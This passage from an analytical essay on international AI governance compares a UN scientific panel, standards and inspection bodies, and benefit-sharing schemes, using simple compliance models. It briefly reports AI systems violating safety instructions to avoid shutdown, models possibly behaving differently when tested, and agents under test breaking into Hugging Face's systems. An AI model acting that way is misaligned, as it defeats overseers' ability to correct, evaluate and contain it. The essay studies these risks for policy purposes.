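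Governments instead control the panel before and after it writes its reports. They approve the members, hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year, and can reconsider the panel's terms of reference during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. They exercise this control collectively, which is how the United States came to be outvoted. V2 predicts that states whose participation matters most will receive more say. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, but the nationality rule limits it to two of the 40 seats. The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty and the UN's competence, not the number of seats, but the panel still has no special role for the country whose companies know the most about AI.

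### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The panel also reported real benefits, such as a program in India that screened over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The program worked because a care network already existed to treat the patients found by the screening.

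The panel also described a high concentration of power. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 percent of all notable models. The panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

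The panel could not draw confident conclusions on several questions that matter for an international agreement. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. It could not say whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. Evidence on jobs was also mixed. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 percent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel has given the two states in the earlier example a shared list of what is known and unknown, which is less than a shared estimate of the danger but still useful.

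The panel called its central difficulty the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This complicates the strategy of seeking knowledge first, because waiting for consensus has consequences too. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, Bengio's answer was that governments should prepare for several plausible futures at once, including both a plateau and rapid acceleration. A commission can help by setting out the possibilities, even if it cannot say which will come true.

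### An expert-led alternative

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, does similar work less formally. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit that India hosted later that month. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes a team of over 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN. The blog Dear Hueman (2026) also mentions two interim updates in late 2025.

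| | Climate panel (IPCC) | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | All non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Experts | 234 from 66 states for a recent assessment | 40 from 37 countries | Over 100 |
| Role of governments | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve summaries | Appoint the members and hear updates | Nominate advisers |
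| Pace | Six to seven years | Yearly, with briefs in between | Editions in 2025 and 2026, with interim updates |

The Safety Report resembles the "less institutionalized" advisory panels that Ho and colleagues thought might suit a fast-moving technology. It does not need a majority in the General Assembly, and it can concentrate on risk, while the UN panel also has to cover education, culture, employment and human rights. But the UN panel can claim a mandate from nearly every state, including the many that have no frontier AI companies. Although the two bodies have separate origins, Bengio leads both, so similar conclusions from them count for less than they would from unconnected groups.

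### Objections to the design

Ho and colleagues worried most about politics. Climate scientists could rely on an established discipline when governments pushed for convenient conclusions, but the study of advanced AI risk has no comparable foundation. Wide representation might then make it harder to reach a meaningful consensus. The UN panel responds by separating evidence from policy. At the launch briefing, Bengio said that truth becomes distorted when it mixes with preferences, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the panel to keep evidence and policy apart. Ressa added that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work.

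That is encouraging, but it comes from the two people in charge. An outside assessment by a center at Fudan University in Shanghai also judged the report's main value to be how quickly experts from different countries had reached consensus. The separation from policy is incomplete, however, because the preliminary report takes two policy positions. It presents a UN-based forum for dialogue as a promising option and suggests that a proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries.

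Independence from companies is harder to secure. The Council on Foreign Relations counted four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. It also criticized the founding resolution for not saying how the panel should set its own rules. By contrast, the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have an assembly of member states that decides on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. After the appointment vote, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Publishing them would take little effort and would let outsiders check whether the members' employers had any influence.

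So far, the panel has answered the charge of slowness well. Its members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, using data up to May. On 21 September they published a brief on a security breach that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people can keep AI agents under control, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so no government could delay the brief. However, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

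Consensus also favors moderate claims, even when the panel works quickly. Ressa called the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A government worried about an unlikely catastrophe may therefore find the report too cautious. The panel responds by labeling its claims carefully. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Bengio on the difference between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree.

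The shortage of research is harder to fix. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while the UN panel's preliminary report lists 386 references, many of them preprints. The gap is partly due to the short time the panel had, but the research itself is also limited. Bengio pointed out that studies of AI and employment take one or two years, so they describe the effects of older systems. Tests of AI capabilities can also mislead, because models may have memorized the answers, and some may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Ho and colleagues suggested that a commission could stimulate research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas. The UN panel can identify gaps in this way, but its mandate is to synthesize existing research, so others would still have to fund and carry out new studies.

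The most important evidence may already exist inside companies. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some checks, such as looking inside a model for signs of dishonesty, require access to the model itself. This problem differs from the one C2 describes. Pooling information works when nobody knows the answer, or when those who do are willing to share it. A company may have good reasons to keep an alarming result private, including trade secrets and the risk of stricter regulation. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and government safety institutes to engage with the panel. They can decline, because the founding resolution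 gives the panel no power to demand data.

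## Common rules and checks first: a standards and monitoring organization

Unlike the UN panel, a standards and monitoring organization would have the power to write safety rules for advanced AI, help governments apply them and, in the stronger proposals, check that they do.

The case for a standards and monitoring organization rests on competition between states. Suppose two states host leading AI companies, and both would be safer if every company had to test its systems for dangerous abilities before release. Testing takes time and money, so if only one state requires it, that state slows down its own companies while its rival's carry on. It may also gain little safety, because a dangerous system released abroad can still harm it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass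 destruction if its developers were careless. Each state then has a reason to relax its rules whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although researchers dispute whether the leading AI states face one.

Baker and colleagues saw signs of this pressure in Washington and Beijing. Technology lobbyists told Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, and senior legislators from both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid arguments that falling behind was the greater threat to security. Politicians do cite the competition, but it may not have decided the outcome, since companies have their own reasons to resist regulation.

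### Two jobs with different problems

Ho and colleagues give the organization two objectives, harmonizing regulation and monitoring compliance, and say its emphasis should depend on the problem. These objectives involve different cooperation problems, so the theory predicts a different body for each.

Differences between national rules cause problems even when nobody wants to cheat. A developer may have to satisfy several sets of requirements, and some developers may refuse to export powerful systems to countries whose rules they consider unsuitable. A common standard reduces these problems and saves smaller regulators from designing their own. Koremenos and colleagues use technical standards as their example of an issue with no enforcement problem. Everyone benefits when more states take part, so membership tends to be open. A central body such as the International Telecommunication Union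 is still useful, because several standards might work equally well and states need to settle on one.

Governments may still disagree about which standard to adopt. *International AI Institutions* cites von Ingersleben's finding that technical experts from rivals such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. States may also be tempted to cheat on some safety standards. A state that uses its own format for reporting AI accidents mainly inconveniences itself, but a state that lets its companies skip an expensive test saves them money while other states share the risk. Rules that are expensive to follow therefore need checks on compliance.

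Checking compliance involves both an enforcement problem and uncertainty about behavior. Koremenos and colleagues argue that the combination is much worse than either problem alone, because states cannot respond to cheating they do not see. The table compares the two jobs, and its scores are judgments, like those for aviation.

| | Harmonizing rules | Checking compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement problem | Low, unless a rule is costly to follow | High |
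| Uncertainty about behavior | Low, because laws are public | High, because developers train models out of sight |
| Number | High, because nearly every state uses AI | Lower, because few states host the largest data centers |
| Predicted membership | Wide | Restricted (M1) |
| Predicted central body | Helps states settle on a standard (C3) | Collects evidence and judges violations (C1, C4) |

One organization with a single membership rule would therefore suit either setting standards or monitoring, but not both. States could instead let an open body write the standards while a smaller group of states, those with the largest data centers, accepts inspection. The smaller group would have to include every state that could undermine the agreement, just as a river agreement has to include the upstream polluter. Monitoring that left out the United States or China would achieve little.

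### How monitoring changes the incentive to cheat

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much monitoring can achieve. As before, each state gets 3 per round while both keep the agreement, a cheat gets 5 per round until the other side notices and 1 after that, and d measures how much states value the next round. If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, it is worth

5(1 + d + … + dᵏ⁻¹) + dᵏ/(1 − d) = (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d).

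Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3/(1 − d). It is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ 1/2. This gives the earlier thresholds for d of 0.5, 0.71 and 0.79 when the other side detects cheating after one, two and three rounds. If each round is a month and cheating can stay hidden for a year, d has to reach 0.94.

The quantity dᵏ is the present value of a payoff of 1 that arrives when the other side discovers the cheating. In this example, an agreement holds if a state values a payoff on that date at least half as much as a payoff today. The fraction depends on the temptation. In general, dᵏ must be at least

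(temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment),

which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) here. Consider a state that values a payoff a year from now at 90 percent of its present value. With a temptation of 5, it will keep the agreement if cheating would come to light within about six and a half years. With a temptation of 50, dᵏ has to be at least 47/49, and inspectors have to discover the cheating in less than five months. A treaty on minor matters can thus survive slow inspections, but one that limits a technology from which states expect a decisive advantage cannot.

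Inspectors may also miss a violation. If they catch a cheat with probability p in each round, the agreement holds when d is at least 1/(1 + p). This threshold is 0.5 if they always catch cheats, 0.67 if they catch them half the time, and 0.8 if they catch them a quarter of the time.

In both calculations, the inspectors only report cheating, and the other state punishes it by ending cooperation. Fear of that response keeps the agreement in place, so the model assumes that the response will still hurt the cheater. If a secret project gave a state a lasting lead, the other state might no longer be able to reduce the cheater's payoff to 1, and inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that everyone was keeping. This is another reason for a central body that can interpret ambiguous evidence as well as collect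 it.

### How existing bodies check their members

The least intrusive method is self-reporting, which states use under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Four bodies that often serve as models for AI institutions use more intrusive methods.

| Body | What it checks | What can happen to a violator |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Whether governments supervise their airlines, airports and air traffic control properly | Other states can keep its aircraft out of their airspace |
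| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether governments apply its shipping rules | Port authorities in other states can detain unsafe ships |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether laws against money laundering exist and work | The FATF lists it publicly, and its members can tell banks to treat its transactions with extra caution |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use | The agency's Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |

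The first three audit governments and leave governments to supervise companies. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, explains how its audits work. Auditors ask a state's aviation authorities a standard set of questions, such as whether the law gives inspectors access to aircraft, whether the inspectors are properly trained and whether officials act on the problems they find. If the state cannot produce enough evidence of compliance, ICAO records a finding and lowers the state's score. ICAO can check new laws and procedures from its headquarters, but some questions require a visit.

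The average audit score in those three years was 68.67 percent, a quarter of a century after the program began. States scored lowest on resolving known safety problems (57.14 percent), followed by continuing surveillance of airlines and other license holders (63.07 percent). They found it easier to pass laws than to enforce them, so an AI body that checked only whether states had adopted its standards would overestimate compliance. States can also delay audits. ICAO carried out almost 100 activities in the period, and states had another ten postponed. Powerful countries do take part, however. The Air Current reported that an audit of the American regulator found no "significant safety concern", ICAO's label for its most serious findings.

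The IAEA has to allow for the possibility that the government itself is cheating. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. They can sometimes raise the alarm without discovering a hidden weapons program, because, as Baker and colleagues note, states can treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation.

None of the four bodies can force a state to comply. Each depends on other states to close their airspace, detain ships, restrict banking or vote for sanctions. Koremenos and colleagues point out that such an institution will last only if the states expected to impose penalties have a reason to do so. Aviation meets this condition easily, because a government protects its own citizens by banning a badly supervised airline. But states that impose sanctions over a nuclear program may lose trade or an ally.

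### Certifying countries

The most developed proposal for AI follows the aviation model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or individual AI projects, for meeting international standards of AI oversight. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organization would judge whether the state's laws were strict enough and whether the state enforced them.

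In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack describe how a few major states could found the organization, agree on minimum standards and then draw in others. To be certified, a state would have to ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries, and it might also have to ban exports of AI inputs, such as specialized chips, to those countries. Each new member would enlarge the market closed to outsiders, giving the remaining states a stronger reason to apply.

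This design addresses two weaknesses of membership clubs. A country that stays out of a safety agreement still benefits from other countries' caution, but the trade ban shuts it out of members' markets. The ban also gives members a reason to enforce it, because a state that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a trade loss of more than 2 per round would make cheating less attractive than complying even in a single round, provided the other members imposed it.

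The size of that loss depends on the country. A small exporter would be badly hurt by losing access to the markets of several large economies. The United States and China have large home markets, and excluding either would also hurt the states that excluded it. Customs officials would also have to find out whether a car or software made in a certified country relied on AI from somewhere else, which would be difficult in practice.

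Trager and colleagues exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes because they expect those to need a different approach. Their proposal therefore covers cases where a government and its regulator are likely to want the same thing. A national regulator would be in no position to expose a dangerous system that its own government was secretly developing for its own use.

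### An inspectorate on the nuclear model

Others want inspectors who answer to an international agency. According to *International AI Institutions*, OpenAI head Sam Altman and others proposed a body that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers deploy those systems. Guest proposed combining on-site inspections with monitoring through the chips themselves. Chesterman suggested a narrower agency whose main prohibition would cover weapons that act without meaningful human control and systems that people might be unable to contain. The agency Nindler proposed could, in extreme cases, ask the Security Council to authorize force.

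The usual objection is that AI is not much like nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the dangers. Supporters reply that advanced AI also has a physical bottleneck, because developers need large numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors could track somewhat as they track nuclear material.

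Hatz also covers the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organization. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI inspectorate that froze the current ranking of AI powers could meet the same objection. Better inspections would not remove that objection, because the underlying obstacle would be a distribution problem.

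### What inspectors could establish

An agreement could require developers to test whether each powerful new model can help people build weapons, and to reduce any serious danger before releasing it widely. Baker and colleagues divide what inspectors would have to confirm into declared and undeclared activity. For declared activity, inspectors would check that a developer trained the model as it said it did and that the model passes the required tests. For undeclared activity, they would check that known data centers are not doing undeclared work and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. The analysis, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

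Inspectors could check a known data center in several ways. Security features in the chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached to the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure electricity use, which would help inspectors estimate how much computing took place and whether the declared projects account for all of it. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training project on a separate computer that both sides trust, to check that it produces the claimed result.

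The other three methods rely on people. States could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff, and use their intelligence agencies. These methods are the main way to find a secret data center, which would have no devices to inspect, though satellite images could also help. They need little new technology, so states could start using them soon. How well they would work is unclear, because a government might choose loyal employees or train them to lie.

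Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually develop all six methods, and that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself. But they expect that a determined state could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that many ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often take their place. For now, states would have to accept either more intrusive inspections or less certainty.

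Several imperfect methods can together be as effective as one good one. Suppose, for illustration, that each method has a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation in any round. With one method, d must be at least 0.77 under the formula above. With three independent methods, the chance of exposure rises to about 66 percent and the minimum d falls to 0.60. With all six, the minimum d is 0.53, close to the lowest possible value of 0.5. The benefit is smaller if the same factor weakens several methods at once, as a loyal workforce would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

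Even perfect verification would only show that states were following a technical rule. Inspectors might confirm that a model used less than a certain amount of computing power or scored below a limit on a dangerous-capability test. Baker and colleagues stress that whether such a rule reduces the danger is a separate question. Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, 1,000 chips could train a model equivalent to one that took 10,000 chips two years earlier, and a system designed to monitor the largest projects could miss it. Inspectors would then have to lower the threshold and monitor many more places.

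### Slow standards, secrets and absent states

International standard setting is slow, while AI changes quickly and unpredictably. Ho and colleagues suggest that the organization work with faster expert bodies and use expedited procedures. For urgent risks, a small group of states with the most advanced AI could act first, and others could join later. An AI agreement could also save time by following the aviation treaty, which puts detailed safety standards in annexes that ICAO can revise without renegotiating the treaty. The agreement could set out lasting duties, such as testing before release, and leave the choice of tests to an annex. States would still have to decide which systems the rules should cover, which is hard because billions of people already use AI and a model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next.

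Secrecy is a harder problem because inspections can reveal what gives a state or company its advantage. According to *International AI Institutions*, the certification plan reduces this risk by leaving inspections to national regulators, although the international body could provide monitoring for governments that lack the capacity. This protects secrets well but gives less assurance against a government that cheats. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might examine large training projects without exposing their contents, and Baker and colleagues want devices that both sides have checked for hidden functions. Both ideas depend on technology that needs more development and on negotiations that could fail. States agreed on inspections for chemical weapons after difficult talks, but they never agreed on them for biological weapons.

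Verification could also give too much power to whoever runs it. The danger is greatest if a device that monitors chips can also shut them down. Baker and colleagues propose limiting inspections to very large projects and requiring several parties to approve any use of enforcement powers.

States might stay out, but Ho and colleagues reply that many states that are not full members of the FATF follow its standards because they consider them to be in their own interest. Financial and technical help, or promised access to advanced AI or computing power, could attract others. A small founding group would reach decisions more easily but might have more trouble recruiting states that had no part in writing the rules. Hatz notes a related criticism, also made of the nuclear regime, that clubs of advanced states can deepen global inequality.

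These incentives work best on states that need something from the founders. The United States has the leading AI companies, and China has a large market and AI industry of its own, so neither would join for technical help. Each would accept inspectors only if it believed the other's compliance was worth it. Koremenos and colleagues observe that a state reveals something about its goals by agreeing to inspections, even before inspectors find anything.

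## Sharing the gains first: a benefit-sharing collaborative

Most countries, unlike the United States and China, have no leading AI company, so joining an agreement on advanced AI would mean accepting limits on a technology that others already own. Most notable AI models come from American or Chinese institutions, and most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters is American.

Supporters of a benefit-sharing collaborative argue that these governments will refuse rules that fix this ranking in place unless they also share in the gains. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a treaty-based research body, adds the fairness argument that the states a technology race would sideline are also likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. The proposal would therefore write benefit sharing into the body's constitution. In *Options and Motivations for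 International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues expect that some countries with smaller AI sectors will evade an agreement, or never join it, if they think it would hold back their own industries.

For now, this objection may be weaker than it sounds. A country with no plans to train a frontier model gives up little by accepting rules for frontier models, and its refusal does little harm. Both will change if training keeps getting cheaper. At the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a tenfold drop every two years, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in six years. So the states whose agreement matters most are those that could build dangerous systems later, and an offer to them has to keep its value until then.

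### Two aims that pull apart

Ho and colleagues give the collaborative two aims. The first is to support development in countries that private companies may serve poorly. Companies may build systems that lack a country's languages or reflect the wrong values, charge more than people there can afford, or restrict access so tightly that nobody can adapt the systems to local needs. A collaborative could pool money from its members and from aid programs, commission suitable systems, and pay for training and infrastructure. The second aim, which they call more speculative, is to offer access as a reward for joining a safety regime, such as one that requires stricter regulation or limits military AI.

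| | Development | Incentive to join a regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who matters most | People whom the market serves badly | Governments that could build or misuse dangerous systems |
| What the body offers | Affordable systems, with training and infrastructure | Access valuable enough to outweigh the cost of the rules |
| Who qualifies | Those in need | Those who comply |
| If a government breaks the rules | Help continues | Access stops |

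The aims conflict in the last row. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies that could transform life for the better, including people who did nothing to create them. It gives the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations to protect their business, while women and babies died in births that the instrument could have made safer. If individuals hold such a claim, they do not lose it when their government turns away inspectors, which is a reason to oppose conditions on basic help.

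The argument does not apply to every use of AI, however. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the human rights part of their case weakens once people's basic needs are met, and that in most situations AI is not yet necessary to meet those needs. Access to AI is also not always enough. Two billion people have no internet connection, and the eye-screening program in India depended on an existing care network. Ho and colleagues therefore doubt that a collaborative would do more for poor countries than other kinds of aid.

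### What the theory predicts

The collaborative addresses a distribution problem among very unequal states, so M3 predicts wide membership and S2 predicts issue linkage. S1 also predicts linkage, since a large and varied group offers more trades. Koremenos and colleagues note that rich countries often link environmental agreements to development and technology when they need poorer countries, which care less about the environment, to take part. An AI agreement could similarly offer states access to AI in exchange for accepting safety rules.

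V2 predicts that members who contribute more will want more say. The leading AI states would supply most of the money, computing power and models, and would probably ask for something like the IMF's weighted votes. That arrangement would give them leverage over weaker members as well as control of the collaborative. Koremenos and colleagues note that the World Bank has considerable influence over weaker states because it can withhold resources.

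Many recipients want benefit sharing to strengthen their technological self-determination, meaning their ability to develop and regulate technology according to their own values. A body controlled by suppliers could instead make them more dependent. Dennis and colleagues warn of conditions that forbid recipients to build competing models or require them to use the supplier's cloud services. They cite the precedent of the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, under which many projects that transferred green technology came with intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

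Misuse is a further problem. AI that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help someone find a poison, and a supplier cannot be sure which a government intends. Under M2, this uncertainty about preferences favors a narrower membership with demanding entry requirements. Ho and colleagues reach the same conclusion without using the theory. They suggest that the collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only states that have already joined a safety regime.

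Rewarding governments for joining makes demanding entry requirements a weaker filter, because a government that wants the technology for a weapons program will find the reward attractive too. Candidates therefore have to meet the requirements before they receive the reward. For example, a government might have to pass a safety law and open its data centers to inspectors before it gets access.

One way to satisfy both M3 and M2 is to distribute benefits according to how dangerous they are. Every state could receive money, internet infrastructure and specialized tools such as the eye-screening program, but only states that met the entry requirements would get the most capable general-purpose systems. Dennis and colleagues recommend something close to the first half of this plan. They think funding for digital infrastructure and development applications is promising, carries little risk and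 could begin at once.

### When a reward keeps a state in

Suppose a state gets 3 in each round if it stays outside a safety regime and 2 if it joins, because the rules reduce its payoff by 1. It will stay out. If members also receive access to advanced AI worth 2, joining brings 4 and the state has a reason to accept the rules. But if nobody can take the access back, the state can join, collect it and leave. It then gets 5, the 3 from being outside plus the 2 from access, so a supplier that foresees this will not make the offer.

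The outcome depends on the form of access. With hosted access, the model runs on the supplier's computers and the state uses it over the internet, so the supplier can cut the state off. Suppose the state breaks the rules secretly and keeps its access for k rounds before anyone notices. It gets 5 in each of those rounds and 3 afterwards, compared with 4 in every round if it complies. By the formula for monitoring, it complies if dᵏ is at least

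(5 − 4) / (5 − 3) = 1/2.

In general, dᵏ must be at least the cost of the rules divided by the value of the access. If access were worth 4 instead of 2, dᵏ would need to be only 1/4. A generous offer can therefore partly make up for slow inspections, but the incentive still works only alongside a monitoring body that can discover when the state has broken the rules.

A supplier can also hand over the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but it cannot get them back, and anyone with enough computing power can use them to run the model. The copy loses value as better models appear, which gives the supplier some influence. Suppose the copy loses half its value each round, while members receive a new model worth 2 every round. Leaving is then worth 3/(1 − d) + 2/(1 − d/2), and staying is worth 4/(1 − d). Staying is at least as good when d is 2/3 or more, so a steady stream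 of new models could keep a patient state in the collaborative even without hosted access. However, this calculation covers only the copy's value to the recipient. A model that can help someone make a pathogen today will still be able to do so when it is obsolete for every other purpose.

Hosted access is safer, but Ho and colleagues point out that it may be difficult to stop users from imitating a widely available model by training another on its answers. A state that had done this for a few years would lose less if the supplier cut it off.

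The supplier's power to withdraw access also creates a risk for the recipient. If the state accepts the rules and the supplier then breaks its promise, the state gets only 2. If the state expects the supplier to deliver with probability p, joining is worth 2 + 2p, which reaches the 3 it could get outside only if p is at least 1/2. The state could leave after a broken promise, but by then it might have closed its own AI program and lost the staff. Dennis and colleagues raise this danger and call for commitment and accountability mechanisms. Access that one government can switch off at will therefore protects well against cheating by recipients but poorly against cheating by suppliers. A collaborative could improve on this by letting a joint body decide, under agreed rules, when to suspend a member.

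Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things states could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. The entries in the example below are judgments about how each would work as an incentive.

| What members receive | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Hardly, once delivered | High for large quantities |
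| Rented computing power | Yes | Moderate, since the supplier can watch for suspicious use |
| Hosted access to models | Yes, except for what users have copied | Moderate |
| Model weights | No | High for the most capable models |
| A share of profits or tax revenue | Yes, future payments | Low |

Money does well in this comparison, and sharing it could also make an AI race less dangerous. A state that trails in the race may take risks because it fears losing everything, and a credible promise of a share in the winner's gains would reduce that fear. Sharing technology could have the opposite effect. Dennis and colleagues cite models by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which it narrows the gap and tempts a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. But money does not give a country the skills to build or govern AI, so it does little for self-determination.

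### Rewards or sanctions

Leading states could also threaten outsiders instead of paying them. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, studied how states respond when others' behavior harms them. If the harm runs both ways, states tend to make narrow agreements in which each restrains itself as long as the other does. If it runs one way, as from an upstream state to a downstream one, the state causing the harm gains nothing from such a deal, so the victims have to link the problem to another issue. Strong victims tend to use sanctions, while weak ones, such as the Netherlands on the Rhine, tend to use rewards.

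AI does not fit this theory neatly because the direction of harm may change. Today the most capable systems come from the strongest states, so most of the possible victims are weak. According to the theory, they would have to reward the United States or China for restraint, but they have little to offer beyond access to their markets, minerals or energy. Later, as training gets cheaper, careless developers in smaller countries could endanger the strongest states as well, and the theory would then predict sanctions more than rewards. This is a serious difficulty for the collaborative because the states best able to pay for cooperation have the least need to do so.

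Leaders might pay anyway if sanctions were costly or unreliable, since a chip embargo deprives companies of sales and gives the target a reason to develop its own supply. They can also combine payments with sanctions. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and members restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stay out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals of both kinds. Some offer AI resources to states that are not at the forefront, and others, like the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, rely on trade restrictions.

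### What earlier bargains achieved

The best-known exchange of technology for restraint is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Nearly every state has joined, and India, Israel and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states that never did. The promise of peaceful nuclear technology may have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because many members did not want nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states unwilling to give up nuclear weapons generally refuse to sign rather than sign and cheat, but there have been important exceptions. Iraq ran a secret weapons program as a member, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

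India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take back the reactor or the expertise. Supplier countries responded to the test by forming a group to limit sensitive exports. Many developing countries in the treaty object to these limits, because the treaty promised them the fullest possible exchange of peaceful technology without saying how much they would get. An AI agreement that promised "access" in equally general terms would invite the same dispute.

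The nuclear fuel bank deals with the fear that suppliers will renege. The IAEA opened it in Kazakhstan in 2017 with about $150 million in voluntary contributions, and stocked it with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is suitable for power stations but not for bombs. If politics interrupts a country's fuel supply, the country can buy from the bank at the market price, provided that inspectors have found no problem with its nuclear activities. The country keeps the right to enrich uranium itself. The decision to supply therefore does not depend on any one supplier's interests, and recipients of hosted AI access would need the same assurance. Access to fuel can also run out, since a reactor needs new fuel regularly. An AI counterpart might hold a reserve of computing time for countries whose provider had cut them off for political reasons. A reserve of model weights would work less well,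 because running a model does not use it up.

Gavi, the vaccine alliance, fits the development aim. Since 2000 it has helped vaccinate more than a billion children, partly by promising manufacturers a market for vaccines that poor countries could not otherwise afford. Ho and colleagues suggest that a collaborative could make similar contracts with AI companies. But vaccines can't be used to attack anyone, so Gavi can give them to any country poor enough to qualify and has never had to consider what a government intends to do with them. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether access to AI can persuade states to accept safety rules.

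Gavi is also a test of V2. Donor governments and recipient governments have five seats each on its board, although the donors provide most of the money. Equal seats have not removed the donors' influence, because donors can stop paying. In June 2025 the United States announced that it would no longer contribute, and Gavi raised a little over $9 billion toward a five-year budget of $11.9 billion. A collaborative that relied on voluntary funding could have equal votes and still depend on a few governments.

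### Who would pay, and who else is selling

The UN's plans for AI have the same weakness. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led group of experts, the General Assembly has adopted a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and the Secretary-General has reported on ways to pay for this work. These funding options are voluntary. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global fund. Every donor has a reason to wait for the others, and the fund would support development without requiring recipients to accept safety rules.

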